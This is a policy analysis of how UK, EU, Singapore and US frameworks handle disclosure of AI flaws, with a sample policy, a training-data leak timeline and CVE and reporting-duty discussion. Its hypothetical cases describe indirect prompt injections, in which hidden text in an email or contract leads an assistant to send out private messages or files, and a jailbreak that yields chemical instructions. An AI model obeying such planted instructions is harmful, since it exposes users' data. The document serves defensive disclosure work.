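Computer Weekly reports that many British security professionals fear the unauthorised-access offence could criminalise their work, because they sometimes need to access a computer without explicit permission. *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act* (Computing, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, pledged to change the law to give a statutory defence to researchers who find and report vulnerabilities and meet certain safeguards.

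Progress since then has been slow. In a written answer in February, the government said it was still reviewing the Act (Parallel Parliament, *Cybersecurity*, 2026). The next day, the opposition proposed a clause that would have required ministers to review the need for a defence within a year of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill becoming law (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026). In April, the CyberUp Campaign argued that the UK was falling behind countries that protect researchers better (SecurityBrief UK, *Campaign urges UK cyber law reform to back researchers*, 2026).

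By May there was a proposal, but Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the government, told The Record that it was "much narrower" than the legal safe harbour researchers had hoped for. No legal defence seems to have become law yet, so researchers in the UK still depend on each company's consent.

### A policy for a small developer

Suppose a six-person company further trains an open model on contracts to help small businesses draft their own. The company releases the new model for anyone to download and runs a demo on its website. Its policy could read as follows.

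| Element | Draft wording | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Email our security address or use the web form. You don't have to give your name. | Email from the UK guide, form and anonymity from the NCSC |
| Report | Tell us the model version, your exact prompt and settings, and how many attempts worked. | Steps to reproduce from the NCSC, details for models illustrative |
| Scope | This policy covers our model, its training data and our demo. We will pass on flaws in the original model to its developer. | Scope from the NCSC and ISO, wording illustrative |
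| Testing | Test your own copy as much as you like. Send the demo no more than 1,000 prompts a day. Stop once you have found one example of private data. | Illustrative |
| Replies | We will reply within 48 hours and tell you within ten working days whether we have confirmed the flaw. | 48 hours from the UK guide, ten days adapted from the NCSC's triage target |
| Fix | Within 30 days we will release a fix or explain how to limit the harm. | Timeline from the UK guide, 30 days illustrative |
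| Publication | You may publish after the fix, or after 90 days without one. Leave out private data. You may warn other affected companies privately at any time. | Publication from the NCSC and ISO, terms illustrative |
| Credit | We will thank you by name if you wish. | NCSC and ISO |
| Legal position | We authorise testing that follows this policy and will not take legal action over it, including under our licence. We cannot consent on behalf of others. | Consent from the 2023 Guidelines, wording illustrative |

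Most of these terms go beyond what the Code requires. HackerOne likewise advises companies preparing for the European Standard to define scope, safe harbour and response times, although the standard doesn't require them. A lawyer should check the last row before a real company uses it, especially if the demo runs on rented servers.

### A training-data leak, day by day

In this example, a researcher reports on a Monday that the model sometimes completes an ordinary opening clause with the name, address and bank details of what looks like a real business owner. In the table below, "required" marks a "shall" provision of the UK Code, "recommended" marks a "should" provision or supporting guidance, and "illustration" marks a detail not found in any of these texts.

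| Day | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Before | The company publishes its policy | Required |
| 1 | The report arrives and gets a reference number | Recommended |
| 2 | A member of staff thanks the researcher, without asking for a non-disclosure agreement | Recommended |
| 3 | An engineer checks the report | Recommended |
| 3 | The engineer runs the prompt 50 times, searches the training data and tries the original model | Illustration |
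| 4 | The company withdraws the model and puts an earlier version on the demo | Recommended |
| 4 | It warns the organisations it knows are running the model | Required |
| 5 | It contacts the business owner and offers help | Recommended |
| 5 | It tells the researcher what it plans to do | Recommended |
| 8–17 | It removes private details from the contracts and retrains the model | Illustration |
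| 18 | The researcher tests the new version | Recommended |
| 22 | The company releases the new version and notifies operators | Required |
| 22 | It publishes a security advisory and credits the researcher | Recommended |
| 52 | The researcher has deleted the leaked details by now | Recommended |

The check on day 3 matters most because language models also invent convincing names and account numbers. The engineer gets the same details in 7 of the 50 runs and finds them in a contract in the training data, which confirms the leak. The original model never produces them, so the company's own training caused the leak.

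Fewer runs could have misled the engineer. If the leak appears in 14% of answers and each run is independent, a single run misses it 86% of the time. The chance that ten runs all miss it is 0.86^10, or about 22%. With 50 runs, the chance falls to roughly 1 in 2,000.

On day 4 the company can use an earlier version, from before it added the contracts, only because it kept a copy. The UK government recommends that small developers of open models keep secure copies of their models and training data for this purpose.

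The company must warn operators because it can't fix the problem in copies that people have already downloaded. It advises operators to stop using the affected version, or at least to block answers that contain bank details. It also posts a notice on the model's download page to reach operators it doesn't know about.

If the leak puts people at risk, UK data-protection law also requires the company to tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, which here means by day 6. This deadline applies whether or not the company follows the Code.

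The company retrains from the original model, since further training might not erase what the leaking version has memorised. It also discovers that staff had saved twelve drafts of the same contract, and a model is more likely to memorise text that is repeated in its training data. It removes the duplicates and the private details, then tests the new model with the opening lines of every contract in the collection, not just the one in the report.

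The advisory on day 22 names the affected version, describes the leak and tells users to switch to the fixed version. It leaves out the prompt, because anyone with an old copy could use it to extract the bank details. Under the NCSC's template, the researcher deletes any retrieved data within a month of the fix, or sooner if they no longer need it. The company can then mark the report as "remediated", but the old copies will still contain the bank details for as long as people keep them.

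### Whether an address is enough

In this example, the email address takes almost no effort to set up, but responding takes up much of a small company's time for three weeks. This is the main objection to treating a contact address as progress. If nobody has time to act on reports, the policy may do harm, because a researcher might wait for a reply while an attacker finds the same flaw. Electronic Specifier's *ETSI releases a report on coordinated vulnerability disclosure* says that without a formal disclosure process, many technology companies can't handle reports in time.

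Small organisations need a first step they can manage. The NCSC wrote its Toolkit for organisations that have no disclosure process, and describes the contents as essentials to get them started. It also warns that finders with nowhere to report a flaw might publish it instead. Only about 20% of technology and connected-device companies had a dedicated contact for reporting vulnerabilities in early 2022, according to ETSI (2022), so even an address would have been an improvement for most. Without an address, the contract company might have learned of the leak from a newspaper or from the business owner.

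The reply is convincing as long as someone reads the messages and can act on them. A company of six could manage this without a security department by having two people take turns checking the inbox, including during holidays, and letting either of them withdraw a model without waiting for approval.

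## Do the provisions cover jailbreaks and other failures that are not software bugs?

The four texts cover stolen credentials and leaked user data, but it is less clear whether they cover jailbreaks. The NCSC and CISA left that question open in 2023. Jailbreaks seem to fit ETSI's definitions, but the exclusions in Singapore's Guidelines probably rule most of them out.

### Three reports about one assistant

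Suppose a company sells an AI assistant that reads a user's email and connects to other services through plug-ins. The company receives three reports. In the first, a researcher shows that a plug-in lets strangers steal login credentials. In the second, another researcher finds that an email with hidden instructions makes the assistant send a user's private messages to an outsider. This is an indirect prompt injection, because the attacker's text reaches the model through material it reads rather than through the user. The third report comes from a user who got past the model's safeguards and obtained instructions for making a dangerous chemical.

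| Report | 2023 Guidelines | UK Code and ETSI standard | Singapore's Guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | Covered | Covered | Covered, if a user reports it |
| Leaked messages | Covered | Covered | Covered, if a user reports it |
| Dangerous instructions | Open | Open, but probably covered | Probably excluded |

The case of the credentials is easy to decide because the flaw is in ordinary code. The NCSC and CISA describe attacks on machine learning as including attacks on the software, workflows and supply chains around a model. ETSI classes AI security as part of cyber security, so a plug-in that leaks credentials is in scope. Singapore's agency covers cyber security risks to AI systems, but its disclosure guideline provides only for reports from users.

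The leaked messages are also in scope, even though the flaw may lie in the model. The NCSC and CISA name prompt injection as a type of attack, and they want AI systems to work "without revealing sensitive data to unauthorised parties". ETSI lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from traditional software. Singapore's agency doesn't exclude this kind of attack, because the attacker is subverting the AI system itself.

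It is less clear whether the Guidelines cover the chemical instructions. The NCSC and CISA write that attacks on AI cause "unintended behaviours", such as "allowing users to perform unauthorised actions". Obtaining forbidden instructions arguably fits that description. The agencies also want providers to put guardrails around a model's outputs where necessary, and to apply controls against malicious use. But they place safety tests outside the scope of the Guidelines. That exclusion appears in an item on testing before release, and the agencies don't say whether it extends to reports received after release, so a provider could argue either way.

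ETSI's wording comes closer to covering jailbreaks. It defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with "specially crafted inputs" so that it produces errors or unintended outcomes, which describes most jailbreaks. ETSI requires Developers and System Operators to design their systems to withstand such attacks. It is still unclear whether jailbreaks are covered, because cyber security usually means protecting a system and its data, and a jailbreak can endanger other people while leaving both unharmed. A definition of "vulnerability" might have settled the question, but neither the UK government nor ETSI provided one.

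Even if the standard covers jailbreaks, the person who finds one may not benefit. The disclosure provision requires a policy but not a particular scope, so a company could publish a policy that excludes jailbreak reports and still conform. But Developers have a separate duty to tell System Operators about any AI security threat they can't resolve, however they learned of it.

The subjects that Singapore's agency excludes include AI safety and misuse. The chemical instructions fit best under AI safety, and a bypass that produced phishing emails would be misuse. But if the same bypass made the assistant delete a user's files, it would be a cyber security risk to the system and therefore in scope. Because the same technique can be in or out of scope, the company's staff would have to look at what each bypass achieved.

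### What the NCSC and the AI Security Institute propose

The NCSC later dealt with jailbreaks directly in *From bugs to bypasses*, a joint post with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The post examines how far cyber security methods can reduce the risks of generative AI. Kate S, the NCSC's technical director for security of AI research, and Robert Kirk, a research scientist at AISI, wrote it. It appeared on the NCSC's blog on 2 September 2025, according to the news aggregator Cyber Tzar (2025).

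They use "safeguard" broadly. Parsons (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*, quotes a passage in which safeguards include both changes to the model, such as training it to refuse requests, and external tools, such as classifiers that screen inputs or outputs. The passage lists indirect prompt injection as a way to bypass these safeguards, along with jailbreaking and hijacking AI agents. In this sense, the leaked messages and the chemical instructions are both safeguard bypasses, although the four texts treat them differently.

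In *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, Rowe says the NCSC and AISI suggest best practice for two kinds of programme. A Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programme rewards people who find a bypass, while a Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programme gives them a way to report one. The advice starts from the NCSC's Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit and also draws on AISI's safeguard evaluations and its experience judging the Gray Swan Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, a competition to attack AI agents.

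A developer needs mature processes for managing security and handling disclosures before starting either programme, or it may mishandle reported bypasses. This advice is somewhat at odds with the UK Code, which requires a disclosure policy from every Developer, including a six-person company. Such a company could reasonably decide that it isn't ready to invite jailbreak reports. It will probably receive some anyway, so its policy should at least specify where to send them.

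Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists three principles for a good programme:

- The developer defines the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success.
- It reviews its safeguards internally and deals with the weaknesses it finds before launch.
- It makes reports easy to track and reproduce, for example with unique IDs and tools for copying and sharing.

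The first principle matters more for jailbreaks than for software flaws because it is harder to tell whether a jailbreak has worked. Someone who steals a password has clearly succeeded, but it may be unclear whether a model has failed when it gives a vague or partly wrong answer to a dangerous question. The second principle should save money, because a developer that launches too early will pay outsiders to find weaknesses its own staff could have found.

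The NCSC and AISI expect disclosure programmes to benefit AI safeguards as they do ordinary software, by helping to keep the safeguards effective after a model's release and encouraging developers to work together. They welcomed the bounty programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently launched, but warned that sorting and managing reports could be costly and that having a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer.

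The NCSC and AISI are much less certain about what should happen after a report arrives. Their questions for further research include how to mitigate a weakness, how to handle an attack that works on several models, and how to judge severity when the developer doesn't know where a model is in use. The last problem doesn't arise in the same way for most software flaws. A bypass that makes a model write rude messages does little harm in a private chatbot, but could do a lot in an agent that answers a hospital's email. The agencies also left open what incentives participants need and how public programmes should be, so a developer can't treat their advice as a finished procedure.

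### Reproducing and fixing a bypass

A bypass can be hard to reproduce because a model's answers vary. If each conversation has a unique ID, the finder can send it to the developer, who can look up exactly what happened, including which version of the model produced the answer. This works for a hosted assistant, but not for an open model running on the finder's own computer.

A fix is also harder to confirm. Suppose a bypass works in 60% of attempts, and retraining cuts that to 2%. Someone who tries 1,000 times can still expect about 20 successes. A software company can usually say that a flaw is absent from version 2.1, but a model's developer would be more accurate if it published the success rate before and after the change and described how it tested.

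Prompt injection may never have a complete fix. ADS's *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches* (2025) reports that the NCSC warned against comparing it with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a website ends up as a command to its database. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by strictly separating data from commands, but language models don't reliably make that distinction. IT Brief UK reported that the NCSC therefore regards current defences as partial and urged caution about products that claim to stop prompt injection altogether. A company that promised to fix every reported problem would break that promise in the case of the leaked messages.

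Developers have better prospects of blocking some jailbreaks. Google has argued against disclosure programmes for jailbreaks, saying that fixes need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both work in AI safety research, and Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for developers. If they are right, a report can be useful within days even though the underlying weakness remains.

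A bypass may also work on models from several companies. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) describes universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, as coordination problems rather than single-vendor bugs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that non-disclosure agreements can hinder this coordination, because it may be unclear whether a finder who signs one company's agreement is allowed to warn another. The 2023 Guidelines ask providers to escalate issues to the wider community, which would suit this case, but the final UK Code doesn't require Developers to warn their competitors.

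### Severity scores

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System measures, among other things, how much an attack harms a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. The bypass that yields chemical instructions may harm none of these, so it could score zero and still be the most dangerous of the three reported problems.

Developers therefore use their own scales, often without publishing them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this lets companies understate a problem, which they have reason to do because admitting to a serious jailbreak damages their reputation. They want developers to publish criteria detailed enough for, say, a biosecurity expert to apply, and ideally to let finders appeal to an independent expert.

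In 2026, Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, published a Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework, an early step toward a shared scale for one kind of harm. It would help to rank a jailbreak that produces attack code, but not one that produces chemical instructions. Companies would also need to apply it in the same way before anyone could compare their results.

### CVE numbers for AI flaws

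The CVE programme has not ruled out AI flaws, but it has concentrated on flaws in products that use models. On 1 October 2025, the board that oversees the programme discussed a draft playbook meant to clarify when a vulnerability in an AI system should get a CVE number (CVE Board, 2025). The draft deals with prompt injection and with model files that run hidden code when a program loads them. The working group that wrote it emphasised that most issues arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. Board members hadn't yet decided whether to publish it as a white paper or a blog post, and they wanted precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits.

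CVE numbers work well when users have a fix to install. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story headlines are scarier than reality* lists CVE-2026-21852, a flaw in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code that could leak data. Users can fix it by updating to version 2.0.65, and security staff can check which version they have, as with any other program.

NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and publishes models, argues that models themselves fall outside the purpose of CVE. In its view, a model under attack is applying its parameters as trained, and the failure lies in an application that didn't detect or limit the hostile input. It allows a possible exception for a model that someone deliberately backdoored during training, because the poisoned weights are a distinct file that people can track.

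This argument is more convincing for the leaked messages than for the chemical instructions. The assistant's developer can change the application so that it sends messages only with the user's approval. An application can also screen for dangerous chemistry, but every company that builds on the model would have to add that screening separately, and some won't. The companies would still benefit from a common name for the weakness, even if it isn't a CVE number.

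techUK (2025) published a broader criticism, which says that businesses wrongly assume the CVE process will work for AI threats. It contrasts AI systems with traditional software, whose static lines of code make flaws fairly simple to record. The Claude Code entry shows that this goes too far for AI products, although it is a fair description of many flaws in models. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, examined entries from 2021 to 2025 because it was unclear whether the programme could capture such flaws adequately. The study separates attacks on models from flaws in the AI supply chain, a distinction that an ordinary CVE number doesn't convey.

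CWE, the companion list of weakness types, goes further by including an entry that covers prompt injection. MITRE revised the entry in April 2026, and CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, hosts a copy. A CVE record for the leaked messages could therefore cite the CWE entry.

The developer is often the first to decide whether a report gets a CVE number. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, each authority describes which vulnerabilities it handles. OpenAI (2025), for example, assigns numbers for technical flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data. The first two reports would meet that description if they concerned OpenAI's products, but the chemical instructions probably would not.

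### The case for one reporting system

Some researchers want a single system for reporting AI flaws of every kind. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by 34 authors from fields including security, law and machine learning, proposes a standard flaw report, legal wording to protect researchers, bounties, and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would send each report to everyone affected. It focuses especially on flaws that affect many developers at once. Longpre and Appel (2025) summarise the proposal in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

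They argue mainly that researchers currently keep many flaws to themselves or tell only one developer. The harms they want to prevent include bad mental health advice and non-consensual intimate images, which a security team wouldn't normally handle. Someone who finds a flaw also shouldn't have to know whether a company classes it as a security, safety or fairness problem before reporting it. The user who obtained the chemical instructions would fill in the same form as the researcher who found the leaky plug-in.

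Such a system needs a wider term than "vulnerability". *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) defines a flaw as "unexpected model behavior that is outside of the defined intent and scope" of the model's design. All three reports could fit this definition. But the model's creators or deployers define its intent and scope, so a vague description would make it hard to show that anything was a flaw. A company could also list a known weakness as a limitation and then argue that the behaviour was expected.

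Part of the proposal now exists. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) introduced FLARE-AI in July 2026 as a way to send one report to everyone who needs to see it. It then delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to take part. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*, it can send reports to CERT/CC, whose experts review each one and arrange disclosure with the affected companies if warranted.

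### The case for keeping content failures apart

The main objection is that security teams already have too much to do. Participants at a CVE Program forum in July 2026 described sharply rising workloads and response demands that they found hard to sustain (CVE Program, 2026). AI tools were producing more reports of ordinary software flaws, including duplicates and false alarms. Adding every biased or offensive answer to the same queue could delay work on a flaw like the leaky plug-in, which an attacker might exploit within hours.

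Staff also need different skills. A security engineer can confirm that a plug-in exposes passwords, but may not know whether instructions for making a chemical would work. One speaker at the forum said that finding the right internal team becomes difficult even for ordinary software flaws as their number grows.

Supporters of a single system can reply that a company can receive all reports through one channel and still send them to different teams. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* proposes forms designed for rapid triage, so the company could send the plug-in report to its security engineers and the report about chemical instructions to a biosecurity or chemistry specialist. Jailbreaks still exist if the company refuses reports of them, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that many people who find them already publish on X.

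That reply answers the worry about delay better than the worry about cost, because somebody still has to read and sort everything that comes through the shared reporting channel. A central body would spare each company some of this work but would need enough staff to do it, and FLARE-AI's small launch provides little evidence of how many reports it could handle.

Secrecy is another reason for separate treatment. Keeping the plug-in flaw private for a few weeks protects users while the company fixes it. But attackers gain little from learning that a chatbot gives bad mental health advice, and users who knew could choose another product, so keeping that quiet mostly protects the company. A single system would therefore need different publication rules for different flaws.

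The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* that Transluce, a non-profit evaluator of AI systems, adopted in August 2026 counts the most severe safeguard weaknesses, such as universal jailbreaks, as security vulnerabilities. When Transluce finds a security vulnerability in a public system, it generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days. It classes most other problems, such as flattery, manipulation and hate speech, as behavioural flaws, and decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice of them.

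The division is sensible, but Transluce's definition of a security vulnerability requires a specific, feasible technical fix to exist. Read literally, the definition could exclude the email attack on the assistant if the attack can only be partly fixed, even though it leaks private messages. A company that borrows the policy would do better to ask whether early publication would help attackers more than users. Under that test, the company would keep the email attack private while it limited what the assistant can send.

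## When should a developer bring in the authorities?

None of the disclosure provisions in the four main texts requires a developer to tell a government authority about a flaw. The 2023 Guidelines from the NCSC and its partners mention governments only as one of the groups with which a provider shares best practice. The disclosure provisions in the UK Code, the ETSI standard and Singapore's Guidelines don't mention authorities.

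The supporting guides don't seem to add a duty to report flaws to a public body. None of the four fictional organisations in the UK's Implementation Guide, or in ETSI's version of it, does so. Singapore's Companion Guide contains only optional controls, so it can't create a duty either.

Several agencies do accept reports, under separate schemes, and an EU law makes reporting compulsory for many products.

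| Text | Whom to notify | When | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Guidelines | Nobody named | Not stated | Voluntary |
| UK Code and ETSI standard | Nobody named | Not stated | Voluntary |
| Singapore's Guidelines | Nobody named | Not stated | Voluntary |
| CISA's AI playbook | CISA and its partners | When the company chooses | Voluntary |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A national response team and the EU's cyber agency | Within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw | Law |

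### CISA's playbook for AI companies

CISA published the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025. It came from the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), the programme through which CISA plans for threats with companies, other agencies and foreign governments. The playbook explains how AI developers and companies that use AI can voluntarily share information about attacks and vulnerabilities.

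A company completes a checklist and sends it to the JCDC. The checklist covers what happened, how the company noticed, which models and systems are affected, and what the company has done to limit the harm. The company also marks how widely recipients may share the information, using a Traffic Light Protocol label. The 2023 Guidelines have the most open label, TLP:CLEAR, which allows anyone to share them. A company reporting an unfixed flaw would choose a much stricter label.

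Suppose the AI company in the bank example sees attackers sending the malicious email to several of its customers. If the company tells the JCDC, CISA can check whether other companies have reported the same email and warn developers whose models might also follow its instructions.

The playbook relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to protect companies that share information. The Act shields them from lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules, exempts what they share from freedom-of-information requests and limits how regulators can use it. Companies must first remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat, so the bank's chat logs would need editing before anyone sent them.

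The Act covers information about security vulnerabilities and ways of defeating security controls, which it defines as those that protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system or its information. The leaked account details clearly qualify. A jailbreak that only produces instructions for making a chemical may not, so a company should take legal advice before assuming the Act protects a report about one.

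### Does the playbook still work in 2026?

CISA doesn't seem to have withdrawn the playbook, but it has fewer people to act on what companies send. The JCDC went from having more than 100 contractors from the technology firm ICF to 10 after a support contract expired in July 2025, a person familiar with the matter told Cybersecurity Dive. CISA had not replaced its chief AI officer by May 2026, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). An industry source told Axios that the cuts had made it harder to know who to share threat intelligence with.

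The US government has also considered an information-sharing centre for AI, which would alert businesses to threats, including vulnerabilities in AI models. The centre had no timeline when Nick Andersen of CISA discussed it with reporters, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

In July 2026 the White House launched a separate clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, to confirm software vulnerabilities and coordinate the distribution of patches. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, describes an order for the Treasury to establish the clearinghouse with voluntary help from the AI industry. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration had not said which agency would run it from day to day, how it would protect sensitive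 data or how it would fit with CISA's programmes.

Gold Eagle isn't an obvious replacement for the playbook, because a company whose own model follows a planted instruction has a different kind of problem to report. According to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), Gold Eagle's participants share vulnerabilities that advanced AI systems have found. These are mostly flaws in ordinary software, such as the programs that hospitals and banks run.

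Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) reported in November that CISA takes part in Gold Eagle, but that the White House left the agency out of public discussions about its new AI task force. An AI company that wants to use the playbook should therefore find a named contact at CISA before it has anything urgent to send.

The legal protection is also uncertain. The 2015 Act lapsed briefly during the 2025 government shutdown, and Congress has since extended it only to 11 December 2026 (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*). Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, wanted any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech. Banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress in November to extend the protections through 2035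 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Until Congress settles this, a company has to check that the Act is in force on the day it shares anything.

### Reporting routes in the UK and Singapore

The UK's Vulnerability Reporting Service is for people who find a flaw in a UK government online service and can't reach its owner. It began at the NCSC, and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre now runs it. It might contact an AI company if a government department used the company's chatbot, but it isn't meant for companies that want to report flaws in their own commercial products.

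That company can report a significant cyber incident directly to the NCSC, which can offer technical help. Companies sometimes hesitate for fear that anything they tell the NCSC will reach a regulator. Under a 2023 agreement with the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, the NCSC doesn't pass on what an organisation has told it in confidence without first seeking the organisation's consent. The regulator also agreed to take cooperation with the NCSC into account when it sets penalties.

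Singapore has a more general route through SingCERT, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's response team, which can put someone who reports a flaw in touch with the organisation responsible. A system owner who reads only the Guidelines could miss it.

### When outside help is worth having

Developers can handle many flaws without involving an authority such as the NCSC. If a flaw affects one company's product, nobody has exploited it and a fix is ready, the developer can release the fix and publish an advisory.

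A coordinator becomes useful when several companies' models share the flaw. The AI company in the bank example could write to its rivals itself, but it may not know which of their models are vulnerable, and a rival might suspect its motives. CERT/CC can contact all of them as a neutral party and propose one publication date, so that no company exposes the others' customers by publishing first.

The same applies when a supplier doesn't answer. Suppose the bank has written to the AI company twice and received only automatic replies. It could take the report to CERT/CC, whose usual 45-day limit gives the AI company a reason to respond. A bank in Singapore could start with SingCERT. Either body can put the bank in touch with the AI company and press for a response, but it can't normally force the company to change its model.

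An attack in progress is the clearest reason for a developer to contact a national cyber agency, even if it has no duty to do so. The agency may know of other victims or recognise the attacker's methods. The developer can get in touch before it finishes its own investigation. A short message with the affected product, the signs of attack and a telephone number is enough at first, and the developer can send details later.

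In all these cases, the developer should keep working on the flaw, since no agency will repair the model for it.

### The EU makes reporting a legal duty

*Get Ready*, a law firm's briefing by Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026), points out that companies have mostly shared vulnerability information voluntarily until now. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act changes that for "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that connects to a device or network. The duty to report began on 11 September 2026. The reporting platform opened the same day, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026).

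A developer must notify the authorities when a vulnerability is actively exploited. ComplexDiscovery quotes the start of the Act's definition, which requires "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability. The exploitation must also have happened without the system owner's permission. The duty doesn't apply when a researcher demonstrates a flaw in good faith. It also doesn't apply when someone jailbreaks an open model on their own computer, because they own the system they are attacking.

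Reports go through a single online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out three steps:

- The manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation.
- It sends a full notification within 72 hours of becoming aware.
- It sends a final report within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available.

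Under the Act itself, a mitigating measure also triggers the final report, so an AI developer that can only filter out an attack must still file one once the filter is ready. Severe incidents that affect a product's security have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due within a month.

The manufacturer sends the report to the computer security incident response team in the country where it has its main establishment, and normally to ENISA at the same time. That team passes the report to its counterparts in the other EU countries where the product is available. It can delay this in exceptional circumstances, for example if wider sharing would create a security risk. The European Commission set out the conditions for such delays in a delegated act, a piece of secondary legislation, in December 2025. No later amendment seems to have changed the reporting deadlines.

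The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the flaw and what they can do about it. If the manufacturer is slow, the response team can tell them instead. Fines for breaking the reporting rules can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the Act exempts small companies from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

From 11 December 2027, when most of the Act starts to apply, manufacturers must also put in place and enforce a policy on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, provide a contact address for reports, and publish information about a flaw once a fix is available. These duties are mandatory, unlike the UK Code's recommendation to publish a disclosure policy.

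### Which AI products the Act covers

The Act has no separate category for AI, so coverage depends on whether the AI is part of a product. A smart speaker with a voice assistant is covered, and so is a coding assistant that programmers install on their computers. Servers that such a product needs in order to work are also covered if the manufacturer designed their software or had it designed under its responsibility.

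A chatbot that people use only through a website is probably not covered, because the Act generally leaves online services to other laws. It is less clear whether the Act applies when an app sends questions to a model hosted by another company. The bank's phone app is a product, but the bank didn't design the AI company's servers. If attackers exploit the model through the app, the bank would be wise to report it even if it is unsure whether it has to, because withdrawing an unnecessary report is easier than explaining why it didn't file a required one.

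It is also hard to tell how the Act applies to open models. A company that releases a model commercially could count as a manufacturer, if model weights are "software" in the Act's sense. A developer that gives a model away outside any business activity doesn't count. The Act also has an intermediate category, the open-source software steward, which is an organisation such as a foundation that gives lasting support to free software meant for commercial use. Many "open" models have licences that restrict their use, so they may not meet the Act's definition of open source.

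ENISA's accounts differ slightly on when stewards must start reporting. Its *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) mentions their duty alongside the September start date, and says it applies only to the extent that they are involved in developing a product. Its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page says stewards will use the platform "once applicable". The page's account fits the Act better, because the article on stewards is among those that apply from December 2027.

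### One flaw in three cities

Suppose a foundation in Amsterdam maintains a free, openly licensed language model. Three companies have each used it to build an assistant that customers install to summarise contracts. One sells its assistant only in London, one only in Singapore and one only in Berlin. Attackers start sending contracts with a hidden sentence that makes the model copy a customer's files to an outside server. All three companies discover this at 9 a.m. on a Monday.

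The Berlin company has the most to do. Its early warning is due by nine on Tuesday and its full notification by nine on Thursday. The following Monday it releases an update that makes the assistant ask for the customer's approval before sending anything, so its final report is due two weeks later.

The German response team shares the report with its counterparts in other EU countries only if the Berlin company's assistant is available there. The Act doesn't require anyone to tell the NCSC or the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore. The London and Singapore companies found the attack themselves, but a fourth company in Toronto that uses the same model might not hear about it.

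The foundation is in the best position to warn that company. It can put a notice on the model's download page and ask CERT/CC to contact companies it can't reach. For now, the Berlin company can choose whether to tell the foundation. From December 2027, the Act will require it to report a flaw in any component, including an open-source one, to whoever maintains it.

| Who tells | Whom | Must or may | Under which text |
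|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin company | German response team and ENISA | Must, within 24 hours | Cyber Resilience Act |
| Berlin company | Affected users | Must | Cyber Resilience Act |
| Berlin company | The foundation | May now, must from December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act |
| Berlin and London companies | Data-protection regulator | Must, within 72 hours, if the leak puts people at risk | EU and UK data-protection law |
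| London company | Organisations that run its assistant | Must, if it claims to follow the Code | UK Code |
| London company | NCSC | May | The NCSC's incident reporting |
| Singapore company | Data-protection regulator | Must, within three days of finding that the breach is serious enough | Personal Data Protection Act |
| Singapore company | SingCERT | May | SingCERT's reporting route |
| Foundation | Organisations that run its model | Must, if it claims to follow the standard | ETSI EN 304 223 |
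| Foundation | Dutch response team and ENISA | May now, must from December 2027 if it is a steward | Cyber Resilience Act |
| Any of them | CISA, CERT/CC and one another | May | CISA's playbook, for CISA |

The data-protection duties apply only if the company is responsible for the leaked personal data. A company that processes it for a business customer must tell that customer, who then deals with the regulator.

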